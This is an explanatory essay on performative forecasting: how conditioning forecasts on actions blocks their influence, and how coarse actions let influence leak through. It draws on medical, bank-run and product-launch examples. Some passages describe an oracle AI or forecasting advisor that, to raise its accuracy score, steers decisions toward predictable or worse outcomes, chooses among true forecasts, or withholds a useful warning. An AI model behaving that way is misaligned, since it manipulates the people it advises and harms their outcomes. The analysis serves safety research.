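# When Conditioning AI Forecasts on Actions Blocks Their Influence, and How Coarse Actions Let It Through

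## Why forecasters are asked what would happen under each action

A performative forecast is a forecast whose publication changes the probability of what it forecasts. Social scientists were analysing such forecasts by the 1950s, and the problem has returned with AI systems that people consult before they act. One proposed remedy is the conditional forecast, where the advisor (the person or AI system that supplies the forecasts) gives a separate forecast for each action the decision maker might take. The reasoning is that a forecast can change the world only by changing what somebody does, so a forecast that takes the action as given can't influence the outcome. Whether this holds depends on how precisely the actions are specified. A surgeon can "operate" and a central bank can "tighten policy" in many ways, and the forecast may still affect which way they choose.

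### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers onto other roads, an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). Suppose a ring road has a 90 percent chance of a jam if the radio station forecasts zero risk, and each extra ten points in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to cut the real risk by five points. If the station announces 80 percent, the real risk drops to 50 percent, so the forecast is wrong because drivers believed it.

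In medicine, a forecast can look accurate and still hurt patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage disease, because the treatment has side effects. The centre decides to keep treating the patients who will probably live longest, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them get poor predictions and lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre is withholding radiotherapy from the patients it was helping and still giving it to patients who benefit little.

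Patients with fast-growing tumours now die sooner, which widens the gap in survival between the two groups. The wider gap makes the model look better because it raises the AUC, the measure researchers usually use to judge such models. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who survives above a randomly chosen patient who does not.

The cancer centre is hypothetical, and the evidence is theorems and a simulation, with no patient data. The theorems cover a simple setting with two groups of patients, an old policy that treated everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome exceeds a threshold. If the outcome is survival and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of it, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. A rise in AUC means harm if doctors used to treat everyone and benefit if they used to treat no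 one. In simulations restricted to treatments that help on average, the AUC of harmful models could still rise by more than 0.1.

Checking calibration does not solve this problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In their setting, a model that improves care must therefore lose its calibration.

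Doctors use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The problem could arise from this kind of use, though that doesn't establish that the score has harmed anyone. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to groups with a predicted survival below 10 percent, stem-cell transplant patients may do worse without it, and their survival figures would never reflect improvements in the machine.

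Sometimes a forecast changes how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such cases "operative" and counts them as self-fulfilling prophecies because they too get in the way of learning. If doctors withdraw treatment from someone who would have died anyway, they can't learn from the death whether the treatment could have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the worry that an AI system could learn from the outcomes of its own decisions, and suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced.

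### Correct forecasts as fixed points

If announcing a probability changes it, a correct forecast has to match the probability that holds after the announcement. Write p for the announced probability and f(p) for the probability that results. The forecast is correct when

p = f(p).

Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f. The ring road's rule, f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, has exactly one, at p = 0.6, so announcing a risk of 60 percent produces a risk of 60 percent.

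Other situations have several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them, and the probability of a run follows the curve

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The curve has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Announcing 30 percent produces a risk of about 25 percent, while announcing 80 percent produces about 82 percent. The newspaper can truthfully publish "10 percent" or "90 percent", so correctness alone does not settle which to print, even though what happens to the bank depends heavily on the choice.

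Some situations have no correct forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) discusses an intensive care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. Any forecast above 70 percent triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20 percent, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90 percent, so no forecast is correct. Boeken and colleagues note that epidemic forecasts can behave the same way, since a prediction of rising Covid-19 cases may prompt the social distancing that prevents the rise.

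The intensive care unit has no fixed point because f jumps at the 70 percent threshold. If f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the risk jump, there is at least one fixed point. If, in addition, any change in the forecast moves the real probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change, there is exactly one fixed point.

### Why accuracy can reward a predictable world

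Suppose somebody pays the advisor for accuracy. A scoring rule is a formula that sets the payment from the forecast and what then happened. The best-known example is the Brier score. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; the score is

−(p − y)².

A forecaster who says 70 percent loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. When the real probability is q, the average score works out to

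−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

If the forecast has no effect on q, the forecaster can change only the first term, and does best by reporting p = q. A scoring rule is proper when honest reporting achieves the best average score, and strictly proper when no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper.

The second term matters once the forecast can move q. It adds 0.25 to the average penalty when the event has a 50 percent chance and nothing when the outcome is certain, so a forecaster who can make the outcome more certain has a reason to do so. Hudson points out that the best-scoring forecast in the intensive care unit is exactly 70 percent. That forecast does not trigger the extra care, so the patient has a 90 percent chance of dying, and the average penalty is 0.13. Any forecast above 70 percent would get the patient treated and raise the average penalty to more than 0.41.

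The result is even worse for the bank. Given its curve, the forecast with the best Brier score is that a run is certain. Announcing that forecast makes the real probability of a run 94.6 percent, for an average penalty of 0.054. An honest forecast of 10 percent would be much better for the bank, but its average penalty is higher, at 0.09.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there is a situation in which influence is damped and only one forecast is correct, yet an incorrect forecast scores better. Under fairly mild smoothness assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero or one. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each, using a score equivalent to Brier's. The best-scoring forecast differed from the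 resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

This matters to people who want AI systems that only predict, which seem safer than AI agents that pursue their own goals. Such a system, often called an oracle AI, answers questions and leaves the acting to humans, but its answers still affect the world through the people who read them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI system maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Hudson points out that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also warn that even a system with no such aim might in effect choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies.

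Hudson lists several ways a model could learn to steer events through its forecasts without being deliberately trained to. The model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Competition might favour models that happen to steer events. A model trained only on historical data might retain an aim that leads it to steer events once its forecasts have effects, or developers might adopt a training method quite different from today's. Hudson's experiments deliberately build the influence into a small simulated world, so they don't show how often a deployed model would learn to steer events by accident.

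One response is to remove the predictor's motive to steer outcomes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training in which the effects of releasing a prediction never feed back as a reward. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise describes a predictor that can forecast how an action would change the world, but whose training objective does not improve when it causes that change. Even if this removes the motive, predictions still influence outcomes. A predictor with no preferences about the bank still has to give the newspaper some number, and depositors will react to it.

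Another response is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues allows such counterfactual questions, for instance by assuming that someone deletes the output at once. The forecast then can't influence its outcome, but it may not answer the decision maker's question. The doctor in the intensive care unit, for example, wants to know what will happen if the patient gets extra care.

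### Asking for one forecast per action

The case for conditional forecasts is easiest to see in a causal graph, a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. The simplest graph of an advised decision is a chain:

**forecast → action → outcome**

The forecast affects the action, the action affects the outcome, and no arrow runs from the forecast straight to the outcome.

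An intervention, written do(A = a), sets a variable A to a value a from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast F of an outcome Y correct when it satisfies the fixed-point condition F = P(Y | do(F)), meaning that the forecast equals the distribution of outcomes that results from issuing it.

Setting an action is different from observing it. Suppose the intensive care unit admits equal numbers of severe and mild patients. As above, 90 percent of severe patients die without extra care and 20 percent die with it. Of the mild patients, 5 percent die without it. If the doctors give extra care only to severe patients, the records will show that 20 percent of patients with extra care died and only 5 percent of those without it, so the care will look harmful. But if the hospital withdrew extra care from everyone, 47.5 percent of all patients would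 die. In symbols, P(death | no extra care) is 5 percent and P(death | do(no extra care)) is 47.5 percent. The two probabilities differ because severity affects both the doctors' choice and the patient's survival. In the graph, severity would have an arrow to each.

A decision maker needs to know what would happen under each action. For treatment decisions, van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly recommend models that predict outcomes under an intervention, or estimate the effect of treatment, over models that predict outcomes under whatever policy doctors followed in the past. With a model of the recommended kind, the cancer centre could have compared how long patients with fast-growing tumours live with and without radiotherapy, and seen which patients it was about to harm.

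Hudson worked out the AI version of the proposal with Johannes Treutlein in 2023 and developed it in the 2025 paper. The advisor gives a forecast for each action the decision maker could take in response, and the decision maker reads them all and picks an action. Hudson writes that "this reaction is the causal pathway by which a prediction affects outcomes", so conditioning on the reaction removes that effect. In the chain above, every route from forecast to outcome passes through the action, so once the action is settled, changing the forecast doesn't change the outcome.

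In the intensive care example, the advisor would report a 90 percent risk of death without extra care and 20 percent with it, instead of a single number that becomes wrong when the doctors act on it. Both numbers are correct whatever the doctors do next. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance, meaning that for a given action, the outcome probabilities don't depend on the forecast. They show which causal graphs guarantee forecast-invariance, and wherever it holds, there is exactly one correct conditional forecast. The three-way choice in the bank example would also disappear if the list of actions covered everything depositors might do in response. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already uses this format when it projects temperatures separately for different air pollution scenarios. The format can also answer the earlier counterfactual question, since "ignore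 the forecast" can be one of the actions.

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive problem. An advisor can lie about an action to stop anyone from taking it, and then the lie is never tested. Better payment rules may solve this problem, but no payment rule removes a separate weak point in the causal argument.

### What counts as an action

According to the argument, the decision maker's reaction is the only path from forecast to outcome. This is true only if "reaction" covers everything the decision maker does differently after reading the forecast, but the list of actions given to the advisor usually covers much less.

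In 2023, Hudson and Treutlein accepted that conditioning on every possible action would leave no room for influence, but noted that the actions listed in practice may be underspecified, in which case some influence survives. Hudson's 2025 paper gives the example of a diner who lists the nearby restaurants as the available actions without saying what to order at each, so a forecast can still affect the choice of meal. Elsewhere, Hudson's general advice is to make the actions "as fine-grained as possible".

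Followed literally, this produces an enormous list. Hudson answers that the decision maker need not compare every pair of actions. With competing advisors and a suitable payment rule, the decision maker can split the list in half, ask for forecasts about each half, keep the better one and repeat. A list of a million actions takes about twenty rounds. The diner could choose the cuisine first, then the restaurant, then the dish. This makes a long list faster to search, but someone still has to write down how the actions differ. Even "extra care" in an intensive care unit leaves open choices about staffing, drugs, timing and when to stop. Hudson and Treutlein thought that describing actions in great detail, though not completely, might make the remaining influence too small to matter, but whether it does depends on which details the list leaves out.

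## How a forecast gets through an action that can be carried out in several ways

Suppose a hospital lists "extra care" as an action without saying which nurse will give it. Once extra care has been chosen, a forecast can still affect the patient's chances only if some nurses are better than others and somebody uses the forecast to decide which one to send. If the nurses are all equally good, the patient's chances are the same whoever turns up. And if the hospital drew up the rota a month ago, today's forecast doesn't change who is on duty.

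"Extra care" is a coarse action, an option on the decision maker's list that people can carry out in more than one way. Each specific way, such as extra care from a particular nurse, is a fine action. Execution means choosing a fine action once the decision maker has chosen the coarse one. A leak occurs if the outcome still depends on the forecast when the listed action stays the same.

### The mixture inside an action

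Write a for the coarse action, b for a fine action and F for the forecast. The probability of an outcome Y is then

P(Y | a, F) = Σ_b P(Y | b) × P(b | a, F),

where Σ_b means adding up over all the fine actions that count as a. The first factor is the effect of a fine action. The second is how often people carry out a in that way after reading F, and it is the only place where the forecast appears on the right-hand side.

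F stands for everything the advisor hands over, including the forecasts for actions nobody takes. A grim forecast for one option can change how people carry out another.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a company that is deciding whether to launch a product. A launch succeeds with probability 0.6 if the team does it carefully and 0.1 if the team does it carelessly. If c is the probability that the team takes care after reading the forecast, then

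P(success | launch, F) = 0.6c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.5c.

An ordinary forecast mixes the outcomes of different actions. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), point out that a standard statistical forecast of a patient's outcome includes a guess about what treatment the patient will get, so it combines the outcome if the patient is treated with the outcome if not. A forecast conditioned on the action removes this mixture but still mixes the outcomes of the different ways of carrying out that action.

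The formula assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the fine action. That would be false if, say, customers read the launch forecast and stayed away, because the forecast would then affect the outcome without going through the decision maker.

It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both execution and outcome. Suppose half the company's products are sound and half are flawed, and a careful launch succeeds 90 percent of the time with a sound product and 30 percent with a flawed one. Careful launches will then succeed 90 percent of the time if the forecast leads the team to launch only the sound products carefully, but 30 percent of the time if it leads the team to do so only for the flawed ones. P(Y | b) therefore varies with the forecast, even though the effect of care on each product hasn't changed. Applying the formula separately to sound and flawed products avoids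 this problem.

Finally, each fine action must have its own fixed chance of success. If "carefully" also covers several ways of launching, with different chances of success, the forecast can still affect the outcome by influencing which one is chosen.

### How large a leak can be

To measure a leak, keep the action the same and compare two forecasts, F and F′. The leak between them is

L = |P(Y | a, F) − P(Y | a, F′)|.

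Let D be the largest difference in effect between any two fine actions that count as a. Let T be the total probability that moves from some fine actions to others when the forecast changes from F to F′, which mathematicians call the total variation distance. If the chance of care rises from 20 to 70 percent, T is 0.5. The bound is

L ≤ D × T.

The proof starts from the probabilities of the fine actions, which add up to one under either forecast. The total gained by some actions therefore equals the total lost by others, and both equal T. Each action's effect stays fixed, so the gains add at most T times the highest effect to the probability of Y, and the losses subtract at least T times the lowest effect. The probability of Y can therefore rise by at most T times the difference between the highest and lowest effects, which is D × T. Swapping F and F′ gives the same limit for a fall.

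The bound rests on the same assumptions as the mixture formula and applies to one yes-or-no event at a time. With only two fine actions it is exact, so the launch leaks half of any change in the chance of care. With more than two, it can be far larger than the real leak. Suppose the team could also launch in a fairly careful way that succeeds half the time, and a change of forecast moves 40 percentage points of probability from "careful" to "fairly careful". The bound is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but the success rates of these two actions differ by only 0.1, so the real leak is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Computing D from only the fine actions whose probabilities change lowers the bound to 0.04.

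There is no leak if either factor is zero. Medical statisticians often assume that the first factor is zero. For example, *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* lists the assumption that variation in how a treatment is given does not affect outcomes.

 A leak-free action needs less than that. Carelessness can be as costly as you like, provided the forecast doesn't change how often it happens.

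### Four teams and one launch

The forecasts the advisor can truthfully give about the launch depend on how the team responds. The table lists four possible teams. The fourth column shows the forecast with the best average Brier score, whether or not it is correct, and the last column shows the largest leak between any two forecasts.

| Team | When it takes care | Correct forecasts | Best-scoring forecast | Largest leak |
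|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraged | Only if the forecast is at least 50% | 10% and 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Complacent | Only if the forecast is below 50% | None | 50% | 50 points |
| Proportional | With a probability equal to the forecast | 20% | 0% | 50 points |
| Unmoved | Half the time, whatever the forecast | 35% | 35% | None |

The discouraged team works carefully when it hears a forecast of 60 percent, and the launch then succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the forecast is 10 percent, the team gives up and becomes careless, which lowers the success rate to 10 percent. Both forecasts are correct, but the forecast of 10 percent has the better average Brier score (−0.09, compared with −0.24), so an advisor paid by that score will announce 10 percent and the launch will probably fail.

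The complacent team relaxes when it hears good odds. If the advisor forecasts a chance of success below 50 percent, the actual chance is 60 percent. Otherwise it is 10 percent, so no forecast is correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that whenever a causal graph leaves open a route from forecast to outcome that avoids the listed action, some situation that fits the graph has no correct forecast. Their proof constructs such a situation on the same principle, with an outcome that follows a certain distribution unless the advisor predicts that distribution.

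The best-scoring forecast for the complacent team is exactly 50 percent, which gives the advisor a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the launch succeeds. The team then takes no care, and the launch has a 10 percent chance of success. A forecast of 49 percent would have made the team careful and raised that chance to 60 percent, but the advisor's average penalty would have been about 0.002 higher, at 0.252.

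As in the intensive care unit, a sharp threshold rules out a correct forecast. If the team's chance of taking care instead fell steadily from 100 percent at a forecast of 40 percent to zero at a forecast of 60 percent, a forecast of about 46 percent would be correct, and the team would take care about 71 percent of the time. The leak would be just as large as before.

With the proportional team, the chance of success is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, and the only correct forecast is 20 percent. An advisor that always announced 20 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but the company couldn't learn from its record that a 60 percent chance was available. The advisor also has a reason to forecast too low. Its average penalty is 0.1 + 0.3p, which is 0.16 for the correct forecast and 0.10 for a forecast of zero, even though the real chance of success is then 10 percent.

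Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on this kind of misreporting implies that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast misses the resulting probability by at most half the slope of f. The slope here is 0.5, so the limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 10. The slope is the difference in effect between careful and careless launches, multiplied by how fast care changes with the forecast, so reducing either one lowers the limit.

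The unmoved team ignores the forecast and launches carefully half the time. Its chance of success is 35 percent whatever the advisor says, so an honest forecast gets the best score. That number is still ambiguous because it averages over careful and careless launches, and it would change if the company retrained the team. A manager who knows that a launch will be careful should not rely on the 35 percent. VanderWeele and Hernan (2013), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, study effects of this kind, which are defined by fixing in advance how often each version of a treatment occurs.

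### Steering the choice with true forecasts

The company now has a second option, "hold off", which succeeds 30 percent of the time and can be done in only one way. The decision maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast, and the discouraged team carries out any launch.

The advisor could report 60 percent for launching and 30 percent for holding off. The company launches, the team takes care, and the launch succeeds 60 percent of the time. The advisor's average score is −0.24. It could instead report 10 percent for launching and still 30 percent for holding off. The company then holds off and succeeds 30 percent of the time, and the advisor's average score is −0.21.

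Both pairs of forecasts are correct, even by a demanding standard. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about every action that might be taken once the forecast is out, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that the forecast rules out. The 10 percent forecast for launching is counterfactually correct because, if the company had launched after reading it, the team would have been careless and the launch would have had a 10 percent chance of success. The advisor earns more from the pair that halves the company's chance of success, and can give that pair without saying anything false.

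With the unmoved team, the advisor would have to lie to achieve this, because the only correct pair of forecasts is 35 percent for launching and 30 percent for holding off. Reporting 20 percent for launching would improve the average score from −0.2275 to −0.21, but a few trial launches would expose the lie. With the discouraged team, trial launches after the 10 percent forecast would confirm it.

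The advisor can score even higher by lying. If it reports 10 percent for launching and a false 5 percent for holding off, the company launches, the discouraged team is careless, and the average score rises to −0.09. Requiring honesty would rule out this report, but the advisor could still choose between the two correct pairs.

Which way the advisor steers the company depends on which outcome is easier to predict. If holding off succeeded 45 percent of the time, its average score would be about −0.25, and an advisor choosing between the correct pairs would prefer the one that leads to a careful launch. If holding off succeeded only 5 percent of the time, the company would launch after either correct pair. The advisor would still report 10 percent for launching, so the company would be right to launch but would do it badly.

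The size of the leak determines whether a correct forecast can change the ranking of the actions. Depending on the forecast, launching's chance of success ranges from 10 to 60 percent, and the 30 percent for holding off lies inside that range. An alternative outside the range would keep its place in the ranking under every correct forecast. If the company could guarantee care and listed "launch carefully" as a separate action, the forecast for that action would be 60 percent and the second pair would disappear.

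### Where execution leaves room

In the launch example, the forecast influences the outcome through effort. People may try harder when they expect to succeed, or when they are afraid of failing, so the same forecast can help one team and hurt another. Effort is also difficult to include in a list of actions, because a manager who chooses "launch carefully" can't be sure that the team will be careful. In medicine, some of the effort shows up in who does the work and how. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* lists the clinician, the equipment and the workflow as things that should not affect the patient's outcome once doctors have chosen a treatment. If they do affect it, the analyst is comparing different treatments "under the same label". The forecast can influence the outcome through these things only if it also affects them, for instance if a senior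 surgeon takes over the operations with the worst predicted outcomes.

Timing is easier to observe. A company that reads a poor forecast in spring might put the launch off until autumn, and it would still have launched. If the forecast was about sales by the end of the year, the delay alone could make it come true. Duration works the same way. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* discusses "starting breastfeeding" as a cause of an infant's weight at three months. Some mothers who start continue for at least three months and others stop sooner, and some supplement with other milk. A worrying forecast of the infant's weight could plausibly affect how long a mother continues and whether she supplements, but she would still have started breastfeeding.

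Allocating resources is a particularly direct way for a forecast to affect outcomes, because institutions often issue forecasts for that purpose. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes that donor livers differ in quality and can lead to different outcomes. "Transplant" is therefore a coarse action, and the forecast's influence would leak through it if surgeons gave the better livers to patients with better predicted survival. The paper treats "no transplant" as having only one version, which simplifies the statistics. But patients who don't get a liver may still get more or less of other kinds of care, so "no transplant" can be a coarse action too.

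Job training is another example. Zezulka and Genin describe caseworkers who use a predicted risk of long-term unemployment to decide who gets a place on one of several training programmes. They report that in Swiss administrative data, workers at high risk were less likely to get into the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit most. This shows that "training" covers programmes of unequal value and that places on them have varied with the worker's prospects, though it doesn't measure what happens when a caseworker sees a new risk score. If caseworkers take a low forecast as a reason to offer a weaker programme, the forecast "this worker will probably stay unemployed even with training" can help make itself true.

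Their hospital example could run the other way. In historical records from Pittsburgh, pneumonia patients with asthma had a low risk of dying because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Zezulka and Genin worry that a low predicted risk could lead doctors to treat such patients at home. Asking for a separate forecast for "admit to hospital" would prevent that mistake. But "admit" covers both intensive care and an ordinary ward, so a reassuring forecast for admitted patients could still make a doctor complacent, like the launch team, and lead them to choose the ward.

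Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, discuss American school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and direct help to those at risk. Conditioning on "gets support" would still let the forecast influence the outcome if the forecast also determined how many hours of tutoring the student received. Their model can represent this because it lets the chance of graduating depend directly on the prediction. But it doesn't separate the effect of an hour of tutoring from the district's response to the forecast, and the mixture formula requires both.

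Many actions are only the first step in a sequence, and people still remember the forecast when they take the next step. In Hudson's restaurant example, a forecast of a poor meal might lead the diner to order something cheap, and if the cheap dishes are also dull, the forecast comes true. A forecast might likewise influence a company that launches a product and then decides each month whether to keep advertising it.

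These later decisions complicate the mixture formula. A company may stop advertising early because sales are already poor, so stopping early is correlated with failure even if it doesn't cause it. Early sales are then a hidden factor that affects both execution and outcome. One solution is to define the fine action as a complete plan, such as "advertise for a year unless sales in the first month fall below a thousand". The forecast can affect which plan the company follows, and each plan can have a fixed effect even though nobody knows in advance when the advertising will stop.

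The last channel is the text around the numbers, since an AI advisor asked for probabilities may also supply reasons, warnings and suggestions. Zezulka and Genin show that the wording can matter a lot. "This worker is at high risk" could mean that the worker will stay unemployed unless somebody intervenes, or that the worker will stay unemployed whatever anybody does. A caseworker inclined to put the neediest first may assume the first meaning and treat the case as urgent, while one who worries about wasting places may assume the second and give up on the case. They argue that forecasts for each available action would remove the ambiguity. Some ambiguity remains if the action is coarse, because "this launch will probably fail" could mean "if you launch in your usual way" or "however you launch".

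Text can cause a leak even when nobody reacts to the numbers. Suppose the unmoved launch team takes care half the time, but always does so when the advisor adds a note naming a specific fault to check. The correct forecast is then 35 percent without the note and 60 percent with it. An experiment that varied only the number would find no leak, though the note raises the correct forecast by 25 points. The Brier score depends only on the number and the outcome, and it averages −0.2275 without the note and −0.24 with it, so the advisor scores slightly higher by withholding the warning.

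People's responses can also change once they suspect someone is steering them. In a scenario that Zezulka and Genin invented, modellers want to narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects. They know caseworkers in Graz reserve the best courses for people at moderate risk, so they label more unemployed women there as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice the risk estimates have shifted. The caseworkers then assume the true risks are higher than the labels, and reserve places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men. In the mixture formula, P(b | a, F) has changed while the courses and their effects have stayed the same, so an estimate of the leak made before the caseworkers became suspicious would no longer hold.

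## Testing whether a list of actions blocks the forecast's influence

A company that suspects a leak in its launch forecasts can draw a diagram of what affects what, or it can collect data by showing different forecasts to teams that are all carrying out the same action. The diagram takes little work and can rule out a leak if it is correct. The company needs data to find out whether a leak exists and how large it is.

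### Following the arrows

The company is hoping for forecast-invariance, the absence of a leak, which Boeken and colleagues write as

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

for every forecast F, where A is the action and Y the outcome.

An analyst can test whether a list of actions blocks the forecast's influence before collecting any outcomes, by applying a criterion called d-separation to a causal graph. The analyst traces every path from the forecast to the outcome, following arrows in either direction. Each path is open or closed, depending on which variables the analyst holds fixed.

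Holding a variable fixed usually blocks the paths that run through it. This applies to a variable in the middle of a chain, such as the action in forecast → action → outcome, and to a common cause, such as severity in treatment ← severity → death. Comparing only equally ill patients removes the link between treatment and death that runs through severity.

The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into, as in talent → admission ← wealth. Suppose a college admits only applicants who are talented or rich. Talent and wealth may be unrelated among the applicants, but an admitted student who isn't rich must be talented. A path through a collider is therefore closed until the analyst fixes the collider or something it affects.

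The action d-separates the forecast from the outcome if fixing the action leaves every path between them closed. Forecast-invariance then holds whatever the probabilities are.

### When a correct forecast is guaranteed

Boeken and colleagues prove that this criterion also settles whether correct forecasts exist. Take a causal graph and consider every model that fits it, meaning every way of filling in the probabilities. Their first theorem is that the following four statements are equivalent:

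- Every model has a conditional forecast that is right about each action that might be taken once the forecast is out.
- Every model has a conditional forecast that is right about all the actions, including those the forecast rules out.
- The outcome is forecast-invariant given the action in every model.
- The action d-separates the forecast from the outcome in the graph.

The graph alone is therefore enough to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists if the actions separate the forecast from the outcome, but not otherwise.

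If the actions separate the forecast from the outcome, the probabilities under each action don't depend on the forecast, so an advisor that reports them is correct. If a path stays open, such as forecast → customers → outcome, the proof builds a model in which the customers' response makes the forecast self-defeating. The customers react only to whether the advisor has forecast certain failure for any action. If it has, they buy and every action succeeds; otherwise, they stay away and every action fails. An advisor that forecasts certain failure for some action is therefore wrong about that action, and one that never does so is wrong about all of them. The same argument applies to longer paths, because each variable can copy the one before it.

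Conditioning helps in the paper's Covid-19 example in the same way as in the intensive care unit. No single forecast of infections is correct, because a high one prompts social distancing and a low one doesn't. But the advisor can correctly forecast many infections without distancing and few with it, and the authorities then choose distancing.

The graph behind the example has only one path, from the forecast through distancing to infections, but a real epidemic has more. People who read a frightening forecast may stay at home before the government acts, and "social distancing" can mean anything from advice to a curfew. Epidemic forecasters in Germany and Poland dealt with the problem differently, by forecasting only over short periods, in which they expected changes in public health measures to have little effect on the numbers.

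An open path removes the guarantee that there is no leak, but it doesn't prove that there is one. The theorem is about all the models that fit a graph, and a company has only one. An arrow from forecast to execution means only that the forecast may affect execution, so the graph also fits a launch team that takes care half the time regardless of the forecast. Effects can also cancel. An optimistic forecast might lose ten points by making the team complacent, then gain them back by drawing in customers. Even if there is a leak, the company's advisor may still have a correct forecast to give, since some leaky teams have one correct forecast and others have several.

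Closed paths are more informative, but only if the graph is right. An analyst who leaves out an arrow assumes that one thing has no effect on another, and the theorem provides no way to check that assumption. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

### Where the separation fails

When the listed action is coarse, the graph contains the path

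**forecast → execution → outcome**

alongside the path through the action. Fixing "launch" does nothing to close it, because the team can still decide how carefully to launch. Fixing the execution as well would close it, which is the case for listing "launch carefully" and "launch carelessly" separately.

It matters how the analyst draws those details. In an appendix, Boeken and colleagues warn that merging several variables into a single "action" can lose a separation that the detailed graph had. Suppose a doctor reads the forecast and chooses a drug, while a ward manager who never sees the forecast gives intensive-care beds to the patients who look most ill. How ill they are also affects whether they survive. With the drug and the bed as separate variables, fixing both closes every path from forecast to survival. If the analyst merges them into one variable called "treatment", that variable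 has arrows coming in from both the forecast and the illness. It is now a collider, and fixing it opens the path

**forecast → treatment ← illness → survival.**

As long as "treatment" still records both the drug and the bed, the forecast is as harmless as before, although the merged graph can't show this. But suppose the hospital records only "intensive treatment" for anyone who got either the strong drug or the bed. Patients whose forecast didn't prompt the strong drug can only be in this group because they got the bed, so they are more ill than the others. The outcome now varies with the forecast among patients with the same recorded action.

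The forecast can also affect the outcome through people other than the decision maker. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, gives the example of car navigation, where a driver's travel time depends on what the app recommended to other drivers. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, mention Zillow, an American property website whose price predictions affect the prices at which houses sell. Suppose a seller asks for a forecast conditional on "list the house in May for $400,000". Even if the seller specified every detail of that action, buyers could still read the prediction and adjust their offers.

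The seller can't fix this by refining the list. The seller could instead keep the forecast private, or ask for forecasts conditional on the buyers' reactions as well. The second option is harder because the seller doesn't choose those reactions.

Hidden common causes of the action and the outcome are a different sort of problem. If surgeons operate on patients who look strong, the graph contains

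**forecast → operation ← strength → survival.**

The operation is a collider here, so selecting patients who had one opens the path between the forecast and the outcome. The forecast may have no effect on a patient's outcome once the surgeon has decided to operate, but it affects which patients surgeons operate on, and therefore how often operations succeed. So the forecast for "patients we choose to operate on" depends on the forecast itself, unlike the forecast for "this patient, if we operate."

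The theorem's main version assumes that no such hidden cause exists. In another appendix, Boeken and colleagues extend it to forecasts that use recorded facts about the case, such as the patient's age, even if those facts share hidden causes with the outcome. This version requires that the action and the recorded facts together separate the outcome from the choice of forecasting model. A hospital that can measure strength could use it by asking for one forecast for strong patients and another for frail patients.

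### Showing people forecasts at random

The direct way to test whether a forecast affects outcomes other than through the listed actions is to hold the action fixed, choose at random which forecast people see, and compare the outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a similar experiment for yes-or-no outcomes. The experimenter draws predictions at random and uses a standard test, such as the chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test, to compare the outcomes. These tests calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

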